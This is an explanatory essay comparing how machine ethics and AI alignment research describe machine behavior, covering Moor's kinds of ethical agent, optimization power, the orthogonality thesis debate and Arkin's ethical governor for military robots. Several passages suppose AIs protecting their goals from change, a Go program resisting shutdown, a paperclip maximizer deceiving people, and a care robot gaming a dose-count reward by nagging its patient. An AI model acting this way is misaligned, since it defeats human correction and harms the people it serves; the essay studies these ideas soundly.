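# How machine ethics and AI alignment described the same concern in different terms

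## The two research communities and their terms

Machine ethics and AI alignment are fields of research on how to make machines behave well, and both took shape after 2000. Machine ethics studies how a machine could itself take moral considerations into account and act on them, and many of its founders were philosophers. AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Its founders expected machines to far exceed human intelligence one day, and until about 2014 they usually called their subject Friendly AI. Researchers in both fields worry that a capable machine may do harm that its builders neither wanted nor foresaw, but they use different vocabularies. Machine ethicists wrote about moral agents, moral competence and ethical governors, while Friendly AI researchers wrote about goal systems, utility functions and optimization power (roughly, how strongly a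 system steers the world toward whatever its goals favor).

### Machine ethics and the artificial moral agent

The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used it in 1987, when he argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, and that people should think about those values explicitly. In 1992 the philosopher Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, was already building "moral robots", programs that played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. The moral robots did better than their amoral competitors.

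More continuous work began with a 2000 article by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent". Allen worked mostly on animal minds, but a journal had invited him to write about anything he liked. He recalled on a Carnegie Council podcast episode, *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, that he had read a remark by one of the pioneers of AI that philosophers ought to tell engineers how to build machines that act ethically. (He can no longer find the remark.) He looked for earlier writing on the question, found very little, and brought in Varner, an ethicist. In an interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) described his starting point as the technical question of whether a computer could work out what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires.

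In 2007, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote that the ultimate goal of machine ethics was a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle, or a set of them, when it decides what to do. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into levels of moral agency and warned that it is hard to say whether machine ethics exists without first agreeing on what counts. Someone who thinks humans are machines may answer that it obviously exists, since humans have ethics, while someone who thinks ethics is only the expression of emotion, and that machines have no emotions, may answer that it obviously does not.

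Wallach and Allen (2009) then brought the subject to a general audience in *Moral machines*. They called the software of the time "ethically blind" because its decision-making involved no explicit moral reasoning. They surveyed ways to change that, from programming moral principles in advance to letting a machine learn from cases.

These researchers all had in mind the artificial moral agent, or AMA, a machine built to recognize moral considerations and let them guide its actions. The term is less demanding than it sounds. A care robot that dropped a task because it detected its patient's distress would partly qualify, even if nobody knew whether it was conscious. Allen compared the word "artificial" in this term to its use in "artificial sweeteners", which are not the same as sugars. He also wanted the word to remind people of their own part in shaping such systems.

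Scholars disagree about who introduced the term "artificial moral agent" (AMA). Allen, Varner and Zinser should get the credit unless an earlier use turns up, because the term appears in the title of their 2000 article. An earlier use is possible, since Danielson was working on artificial morality eight years before them. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) credits Wallach and Allen's 2009 book, which is too late to be the source. The philosopher Anthony Beavers, in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, traces the term to the 2000 article but expands AMA as "automated moral agent" instead of "artificial moral agent".

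### Friendly AI, alignment and the utility function

The other vocabulary comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length study of how to design an AI's goals, through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organization around which this group formed. He used "Friendly AI" as a technical term for a very capable AI whose goals make it good for humanity. In a 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, he argued that it is a mistake to imagine an AI as a kind of person, because a powerful machine could have goals quite unlike human ones and would act on them.

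In the same year, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to behave in some of the same ways, such as acquiring resources and protecting their goals from change, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell, a mainstream computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, also took it up. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are.

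By then most researchers called the subject alignment, a slightly broader term than Friendly AI. Friendly AI is a kind of machine that someone might one day build, whereas alignment is how well a system's aims fit what people want, a question that applies to modest systems as well as superhuman ones.

The group took its main tool, the utility function, from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher. Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, observes that people in AI and robotics generally assume an agent with a fixed goal or utility function, and judge its actions by that standard. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, the usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

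EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is a possible outcome. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the number assigned to that outcome. The formula multiplies the two for each outcome and adds the results.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a playground or keep to the road, and its utility function covers only two outcomes. A parcel delivered by noon is worth 10 and a late one 2. The chance of arriving by noon is 90 percent across the playground and 60 percent by road.

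EU(playground) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

EU(road) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

The robot crosses the playground however many children are there, because the calculation doesn't include them. The designer could add a third outcome, in which the robot knocks a child over, with a utility of −1,000. If the chance of this is 1 percent on the playground and zero on the road, and the playground's chance of arriving by noon falls to 89 percent as a result, the playground scores 8.9 + 0.2 − 10 = −0.9, and the robot takes the road. A machine ethicist might describe the altered robot as sensitive to a morally relevant harm, while in AI alignment terms it has a different utility function.

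Many working systems contain no such list of numbers, but the formula can still describe them, at least in principle. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, even if it never calculates it.

### How the groups described their separation

At first the names overlapped. In a December 2008 talk, Wendell Wallach (2010) said that *Moral Machines* mapped a single new field, and he listed "friendly AI" among that field's names, along with machine morality, computational ethics and robo-ethics. The book's last chapter had a section on how to ensure that an AI equal or superior to humans would be friendly to them. Writers connected with the Singularity Institute also used the shared label. Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton called a 2009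 paper "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence", and Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm followed in 2012 with "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". From the titles alone, Friendly AI would have looked like a branch of machine ethics focused on very powerful machines.

Some readers complained that *Moral Machines* had not given Friendly AI its due. Allen and Wallach responded in a 2012 chapter on objections to their book. They wrote that two separate groups had formed around different expectations. The machine ethics community shared the conservative expectations of computer scientists, who still had basic thresholds to cross. The "singularitarians" of the Singularity Institute expected human-like and superhuman systems in the near future and worried that these could threaten human existence. Allen and Wallach granted that Yudkowsky's project of stable goal systems would have obvious value for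 artificial moral agents if it succeeded, but they asked whether it would succeed and what other technology would have to come first. They also considered it speculative to discuss the moral uses of sophisticated machine learning methods before anyone had developed them. They ended by encouraging the two communities to work together.

This answer to the complaint is polite but rather thin. It attributes the whole difference to forecasting, yet Allen's own forecast in 2010 was not very far from his critics'. He doubted that machine intelligence would take off within 25 to 30 years, but said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren did not live among robots able to do anything a person can do. He wanted to avoid science fiction and keep to the next decade or so. Wallach, in the conversation for the Carnegie Council, remembered critics who called this restriction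 a failure of imagination. Allen admitted there that he would not have predicted how soon after the book Apple's speech assistant, Siri, would reach the mass market.

Machine ethicists, too, sometimes described the other group inaccurately. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that the techno-optimists among believers in a coming "singularity" (a sudden passage to superhuman machine intelligence) expected such machines to be essentially friendly to human beings. Such optimists existed, but Yudkowsky started his project from the expectation that friendliness would not come by itself.

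Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, writing from the alignment side, gave a similar account in a 2017 chapter on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to operate across a wide variety of domains. They noted that two separate communities had studied automated moral decision-making. The "AI risk" community concentrated on advanced general systems, and the "machine ethics" community on more immediate applications of existing AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore cited machine ethics only where it seemed relevant to them, and left out most of the work on military robots. This was a reasonable choice for a survey. If many authors made the same choice, that would help explain why neither community did much to correct the other's vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* still has separate sections for machine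 ethics, artificial moral agency and superintelligence.

Both accounts sort the researchers by the machines they had in mind, which is accurate but leaves out a difference in approach. Machine ethicists mostly tried to give machines some capacity for moral judgment, while Friendly AI researchers mostly tried to work out how a machine could have and keep the right goals. Because the two groups use different terms, it is hard to tell whether these are two projects or two descriptions of one.

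### A test for disputes about words

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a method for cases like this. He counts a dispute as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. To test for this, the parties stop using the expression and try to state, in other words, something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they succeed, the dispute was at least partly substantive, and they can continue with that part. If they fail, it was very likely only verbal. If the new statement contains another suspect word, they stop using that word too and repeat the test.

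His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping the trunk between them, and both always face it. People can argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they aren't allowed to say "go round", they will agree that the man was first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and that he was never behind its back, so they will have nothing left to argue about. But if one of them believes that the man stopped halfway, they will still disagree, because they can state that disagreement without saying "go round".

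Chalmers allows that a dispute can be partly verbal, and real disputes often are. In Moor's puzzle about whether machine ethics exists, for example, one imagined speaker counts humans as machines and the other apparently does not, which may be a difference in usage. But they also disagree about whether ethics is anything more than the expression of emotion, and they could keep arguing about that without using the words "machine ethics". Chalmers also describes the reverse case, in which people seem to agree only because they mean different things by the same sentence. This could be true of two researchers who both say they want "ethical machines".

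The method has a limit that matters particularly for moral language. If a word expresses a very basic concept, people who stop using it may have no other words for stating a real disagreement. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral term is "good". Without that word, its speakers might be unable to say what they disagreed about, but they could still disagree. He thinks such cases are rare in English. The method also doesn't help when the word itself has consequences, as when a court must decide what counts as murder.

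*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two senses of "machine ethics". The broad sense is the project of building autonomous machines that are ethically aligned, meaning that they function in ways that are ethically desirable or at least acceptable. The narrow sense is the attempt to do this by giving machines a capacity for ethical reasoning. Chalmers suggests numbering the senses of a disputed word, so we can call the broad project "machine ethics 1" and the narrow one "machine ethics 2". Friendly AI almost certainly belongs to machine ethics 1, but it belongs to machine ethics 2 only to the extent that a particular design relies on the machine's own ethical reasoning. Once people agree on this, there is no further fact about whether Friendly AI is "really" machine ethics.

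The dispute over *Moral Machines*, by contrast, doesn't depend on the terms "machine ethics", "Friendly AI" and "singularitarian". Without them, the parties still disagree about how soon machines will match or surpass people, and about whether anyone can do useful work on the goals of such machines before they exist. One can also ask, without using any of those terms, whether a machine that reasons well about ethics will behave well as a result.

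## Moral agents and optimizing agents

Machine ethicists and alignment researchers both call the machines they study "agents" and discuss how "intelligent" they could become, but they use the two words differently. Philosophers have no agreed definition of a moral agent. Brey (2014) finds that existing definitions tend to emphasize three features: a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to meet moral standards; and it is responsible for what it does. In AI, an agent is anything that selects actions by their expected results, which can include even a thermostat. It doesn't need a conscience, and nobody has to hold it responsible for what it does.

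Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed AI researchers' definitions of "agent" and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They admitted that their own had too. Machine ethicists and alignment researchers probably formed their ideas of an agent in the same way. Machine ethicists were thinking of nurses and soldiers, and of robots that might work beside them. Alignment researchers often started from chess programs or natural selection, which get results without anything like a conscience.

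### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Machine ethicists relaxed the philosophers' standard to different degrees. James Moor's levels of moral agency are the usual starting point. He explained them with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical-impact agent* is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robotic camel jockeys of Qatar also qualify, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders. The consequences can also be bad. Moor imagined a program that stored each year as two digits, so it compared dates correctly until 2000 and then placed the new years before the old ones.

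An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations in its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount and checks that the customer has the money. A warning device in an aircraft alerts the pilot when the ground is near. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. He also allows for built-in vice, such as when a virus makes a home computer send spam.

An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor took his examples from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. He described such a machine as acting "from" ethics and not merely "according to" it. He left open how to build one, which programmers might do by writing a very large script, training a neural network or running a simulated evolution.

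A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a target. He did not think explicit agents needed consciousness. A chess program plays well without it because it receives the right information and processes it well. He noted that one machine can belong to several levels, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. A cash machine that relaxed its daily limit for a customer stranded abroad would be between the two.

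Moor would have tested a robot's competence in ethics by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. He thought people would understand such a robot best by treating it as if it had beliefs in ethical principles, an understanding of the facts, and a "desire to perform the right action". His definition of an explicit agent omits that desire and includes only identifying and processing ethical information and deciding what should be done. An alignment researcher would want to know where the desire comes from.

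Machine ethicists have their own complaint about the scheme. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that people can reasonably doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all. They set his levels beside the much stricter definitions of the philosopher Kenneth Himma. For Himma, an agent must have intentional mental states, and a moral agent must also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma thinks this takes consciousness. Faced with this range, Tolmeijer and colleagues avoided the word "agent" in their survey and wrote "ethical machine" instead. (They also left "Friendly AI" out of their search terms because they considered it theoretical, and they credited the phrase to Roman Yampolskiy, not to Yudkowsky.)

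### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, moved furthest from the traditional idea of moral agency. They define a moral agent as any agent capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They call this approach, which does not require free will or mental states, "mind-less morality".

The definition does not cover everything that can do harm. It excludes earthquakes, for example, because Floridi and Sanders set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without a direct stimulus from outside; and adaptable, meaning that its experience can change the rules by which it changes state. Moor's digital watch is an ethical-impact agent, but it is not an agent at all under these conditions because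 it is not adaptable.

Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what the observer can see. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a *level of abstraction*. They illustrate the idea with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie made from matchboxes in 1961. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the colored beads in a box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and plays that move. After each game, the operator removes the beads played if Menace lost, doubles them if it tied, and quadruples them if it won, so the losing moves eventually disappear from the boxes.

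Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees that it is interactive and autonomous, but cannot see it adapt. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level it is not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders then imagine two carers on a hospital ward, one human and one machine. Both gather information, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. One kills a patient and the other cures her, and an observer who sees only this behavior cannot tell which carer is the machine. They conclude that both are moral agents, but they distinguish accountability from responsibility. The machine can be *accountable* for a death because it was the source of it, but to be *responsible* it would need the right intentional states.

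Critics have raised two objections to the definition. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* takes the view of the designer, who can see the table of rules that controls the machine. It concludes that, on this view, a machine that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that the tentacles of an octopus also meet the three conditions, so meeting them cannot show that an AI system is an agent in the way a person is. The octopus is a good counterexample if Floridi and Sanders were trying to capture the ordinary meaning of "agent", but a weaker one if they were proposing a new use for the word, and they do describe their approach as a complement to the traditional one.

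In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales instead of drawing a single dividing line. The scales are autonomy, or how far a machine acts without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity, or how far it can register morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy either, but it is designed to protect children. Wallach and Allen call this *operational morality*, because the device's moral significance is still entirely controlled by its designers and users.

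A machine has *functional morality* once it can itself assess moral challenges and respond to them. Machines can approach this through greater autonomy or greater ethical sensitivity. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but very little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on cases in medical ethics, has some ethical sensitivity and hardly any autonomy. Full moral agency, which humans have, combines high levels of both.

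In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik judged that modern AI can show some functional morality, giving the example of a self-driving car that assesses dangers while calculating a route. The example is rather generous, because a car can detect a pedestrian and brake without representing why pedestrians matter. In that case it has much more autonomy than sensitivity, like the autopilot.

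Given this disagreement, *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) suggests using "artificial moral agent" as a term of art for whatever machines the researchers are interested in, and leaving open whether any of them are really moral agents.

### Optimization power

Alignment researchers mostly did without this debate. They use the agent from decision theory, which picks the action with the highest expected utility. Russell's definition of intelligence fits this model. He considers an entity intelligent roughly to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. "Wants" here refers loosely to the outcomes the system tends to bring about, so a system can want things in this sense without feeling anything.

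Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this ability. It requires a list of the possible outcomes and a ranking of them by the system's own preferences. If there are N possible outcomes, and k of them rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, its optimization power is:

log₂(N / k) bits

Suppose a delivery robot can turn left or right at each of ten junctions. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. If it ranks routes by speed and takes the fourth fastest, four routes are at least as good as the one it took, counting that one.

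log₂(1,024 / 4) = log₂(256) = 8 bits

A robot that turned at random would do this well only once in 256 trips, which corresponds to a score of 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The fastest route would score 10 bits, and the slowest would score zero, since every route is at least as good as the slowest. An outcome that is one in a million scores about 20 bits, and one in a trillion about 40. When some outcomes are more likely than others by chance, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of counting them.

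The number does not measure whether the ranking is good. A robot that ranked the same 1,024 routes by how many people it could frighten, and chose the fourth highest, would also score 8 bits.

The ranking is often hard to determine because observers usually have to infer it from behavior. Yudkowsky argued that a claim about what a system wants is justified only if it makes the system's future behavior easier to predict. Without that requirement, one could claim that a hidden mind wanted whatever random-looking sequence came up in 30 coin flips. Even if a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants heads fails the test, because it predicts nothing beyond "it always comes up heads." Talk of optimization becomes useful when people can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and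 he offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

The measure has other limits. Some readers of the original post objected that it depends heavily on the size of the space of outcomes and ignores how many attempts the system needed. Another asked what distinguishes intelligence, on this view, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimization *across domains*, so a high score in one narrow field does not by itself make a system intelligent.

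Bits also measure rank, not value. A discussion of the post *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a problem in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. A large number of bits is therefore not always cause for alarm, since it may reflect a large improvement in rank but very little in value.

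### From "superintelligence" to "machine superoptimizer"

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used this idea to replace the common term "superintelligent", which they distrusted. Their chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which first circulated as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", calls a machine far more capable than any human a "machine superoptimizer".

Their reason came from psychological studies, which find that laypeople associate intelligence with being careful, efficient and socially competent, and with not being dishonest or unreliable. The associations vary between cultures, and in Chinese studies they include modesty and perseverance, but they are favorable nearly everywhere. Muehlhauser and Helm suspected that this was partly due to the affect heuristic, the tendency to draw conclusions about a thing from how one feels about it. On this account, people expect a very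 intelligent machine to have other likable qualities because they like intelligence.

Experts can also wrongly assume that machine intelligence resembles human intelligence. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, citing as partial evidence that criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation between IQ and crime.

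The word "superoptimizer" is meant to prevent this inference. A machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips need not be sentient, and its optimization power gives no reason to expect that it will be honest while making them, modestly decide that it has made enough, or listen to moral argument.

The new term did not catch on, and two years later Bostrom called his book *Superintelligence*. The term is still a useful correction, because it removes a bad reason for trusting a powerful machine, namely the pleasant associations of the word "intelligence". But changing the name does not rule out a good reason. Someone may expect a superhuman machine to behave well because it would be able to think about ethics better than people can.

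### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom answered that expectation with the *orthogonality thesis*, which he named in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In geometry, orthogonal lines are at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, there can be an agent at almost any point. The exceptions are odd cases, such as the goal of being stupid.

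The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that discussions of AI risk treat the possible as likely, and so make hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments show. The possibility of a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is a reason not to assume that intelligence brings kindness, but estimating the danger also requires evidence about the goals that real methods of building AI tend to produce.

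In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) raised a different objection. They reconstructed the argument that AI could end humanity as having two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They would accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

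They argue that "intelligence" means *general intelligence* in the premise about control. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in practically every domain of interest, so it is a greater degree of human intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find effective means to a given end. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

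Müller and Cannon then tried to repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. But people can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them. A machine that exceeded people in practically every domain should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that it could keep just any goal.

Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both. Go programs are already superhuman in this sense, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider more, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can recognize this would not also recognize that its goal is worth questioning.

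Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary Go program of enormous ability. According to those who fear it, the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning, but apparently could never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. They still believe that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, but they do not think the standard argument establishes a risk from superintelligence.

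The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he denies that it would often change the goal as a result. The machine needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to protecting ecosystems will therefore judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and will nearly always keep its current one.

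He allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then rewrite its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing two ways a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. The machine may be able to consider a proposition, or it may also be able to conclude that the proposition is true. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". But if those words mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", the proposition is false in the case Müller and Cannon describe, where everything else is equal. A more intelligent program will be less inclined to believe it, just as it will be less inclined to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

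If "negative utility" means something independent of the program's goal, such as a decrease in the world's happiness, the program may well agree that killing everyone has negative utility. That leaves open whether there are moral facts that would then lead the program to act differently, and Häggström does not settle whether moral realism is true.

Häggström's reply deals well with the charge that the argument uses one word in two senses. A machine can be better than people at ethical reasoning, as one skill among many, and use that skill to pursue any goal. But part of the reply is true by definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found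 something worthier. This protects the orthogonality thesis, but it leaves open which of the two machines an AI company would end up with. Häggström doubts whether people have clear final goals, and a machine trained on human behavior might not have them either.

### Four machines under both descriptions

The two vocabularies agree fairly well about simple machines and come apart over powerful ones.

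| Machine | Kind of ethical agent | Autonomy and ethical sensitivity | Moral agent in the "mind-less" sense? | As an optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Ethical-impact | Operational morality at most | No, because it does not adapt | Very weak |
| Care robot | Implicit or explicit, depending on its design | Functional morality | Yes, if it learns | Moderate, in one domain |
| Paperclip maximizer | Ethical-impact, and perhaps explicit | Very high autonomy, unclear sensitivity | Yes | Extreme, in every domain |
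| Language-model agent, 2026 | Explicit, at least in part | Functional morality | Depends on what the observer can see | Strong on many tasks |

A thermostat has an ethical impact if it keeps a patient warm. It can also count as an optimizer with a preference for, say, 20 degrees. It has two options, heating on or off, so picking the better one counts as log₂(2/1) = 1 bit of optimization. Few people would describe it this way, since its wiring explains everything it does.

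Machine ethicists use the example of a care robot, which may have to decide how often to remind a patient about a medicine, or whether to call her family when she has not moved for some time. These decisions set her health against her privacy and independence. A robot that only sounds an alarm after a fixed delay is an implicit agent, while one that weighs these considerations is an explicit agent. An alignment researcher would look at what the robot is maximizing. If it scores a point for every dose the patient swallows, it might learn to nag her until she gives in, even if it can describe privacy and independence well.

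The paperclip maximizer shows that the machine ethicists' terms don't clearly separate understanding ethics from being motivated by it. To deceive people or bargain with them, the machine would need an excellent understanding of their morality. It could identify and process ethical information, settle conflicts between principles, and produce justifications as persuasive as any philosopher's. These abilities meet much of Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, read literally, yet the machine would not act "from" ethics at all. "Ethical sensitivity" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean noticing moral considerations or responding to them. On Floridi and Sanders's account, the machine is clearly a bad moral agent, because it adapts and can do great evil.

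In 2007 Moor still called explicit ethical agents futuristic. He proposed testing for them by asking for justifications. Language-model agents are programs that carry out tasks for their users with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. Those of 2026 would do well on Moor's test in many ordinary cases, though a good justification does not prove that the stated reasons produced the action.

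Their adaptability raises the same difficulty as Menace's. Someone who watches these agents take notes, remember corrections and change their approach will see them adapt, but someone who knows that the underlying network stays fixed while they work may see only a fixed rule responding to a longer input. Their optimization power is also hard to state in general. One can rank the possible outcomes of a programming task by how many tests the code passes, but nobody has a complete ranking of outcomes for the agents themselves.

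Philosophers already disagree about whether language models are agents and whether they are intelligent. Floridi has described models like ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier does not accept that they lack intelligence, but she questions whether they are agents. She prefers to keep that word for systems that can act autonomously and that things can be "up to", as a decision is up to a person.

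### Without "agent" and "intelligence"

Chalmers's test is to ban the contested words and see what the parties still disagree about. Floridi and van Lier might find that they disagree less than they seem to. Without "agent" and "intelligence", they would have to discuss what language models can do, how they do it, and whether anything in them counts as understanding or purpose. They may disagree about some of that, but we can't tell from their opposing slogans.

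Much of the argument over moral agents also disappears. Himma can agree with Floridi and Sanders that a program on a hospital ward may kill a patient, that it has changed its own rules through experience, and that it is not conscious, so whether to call it a moral agent is a choice about usage. They can still disagree about how much blame designers should bear for the harm a program does after it has left the laboratory and rewritten its own rules. That disagreement doesn't depend on the word "agent", and courts will have to settle the question in any case.

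Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström also remains. It concerns a machine that outperforms people at every mental task, including arguing about ethics, and whose current goal is to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon see no reason to rule out that thinking about this goal would lead the machine to adopt a different one, while Häggström expects that to happen rarely or never.

"Goal" may also be a suspect word here. For Häggström, a machine's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve, while Müller and Cannon write as if a goal were something that a thinker has and can reconsider. Without that word, the question is whether a machine that has made paperclips for years would stop after considering the case against making them. Häggström's answer to Lindenfors doesn't help here, because it only concerns what to call the machine once it has stopped. To predict whether it will stop,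 one has to know how its builders made it, in particular what connects its conclusions about right and wrong to its choice of actions.

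## Ethical governors and utility functions

A builder can connect moral judgments to a machine's actions in two main ways. The first is to add a component that checks each action before the machine carries it out and stops any that would break a rule, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin did with his *ethical governor*. The second, which Friendly AI researchers usually had in mind, is to include moral considerations in the quantity that the machine maximizes, so that bad actions get low scores.

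### Arkin's governor, step by step

Arkin developed the governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology for armed military robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office. He hypothesized that such robots could eventually behave more humanely in war than human soldiers do. He took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on" between the robot's control system and its actuators, the parts that carry out its actions.

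The robot's sensors first classify what they detect, for example as an enemy convoy, and attach a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below the threshold for the mission, the robot is not allowed to fire, though it can move to get a better look.

The control system then proposes a response, which Arkin writes as ρ. It belongs to P, the set of all the robot's possible responses. The unethical lethal responses form a smaller set, P_l-unethical, and the governor has to ensure that for every response the robot carries out:

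ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

To check this, the governor turns the sensor data, the mission details and the proposed response into logical statements, such as that the target is inside the approved zone or close to a medical facility. It compares these statements with a constraint set, C, whose members are the individual constraints c₁, c₂ and so on. Some constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement (a mission's orders about the use of force). Others are obligations to use force, which come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint has a description in ordinary language and a logical form. The prohibition on attacking cultural property has this form:

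TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

An attack violates the prohibition if both parts are true.

The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if it would violate any of them. If it finds no violation, it looks for an obligation that requires force in this situation. It also blocks the attack if there is no such obligation, so the robot never fires merely because it is permitted to. Last, it checks proportionality, which requires that the harm not be excessive for the military purpose. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little harm as possible to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

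When a response fails a check, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, or with an acceptable alternative. Writing G for the governor:

G(ρ) = ρ, if ρ passes every check

G(ρ) = ø or an acceptable alternative, if it fails one

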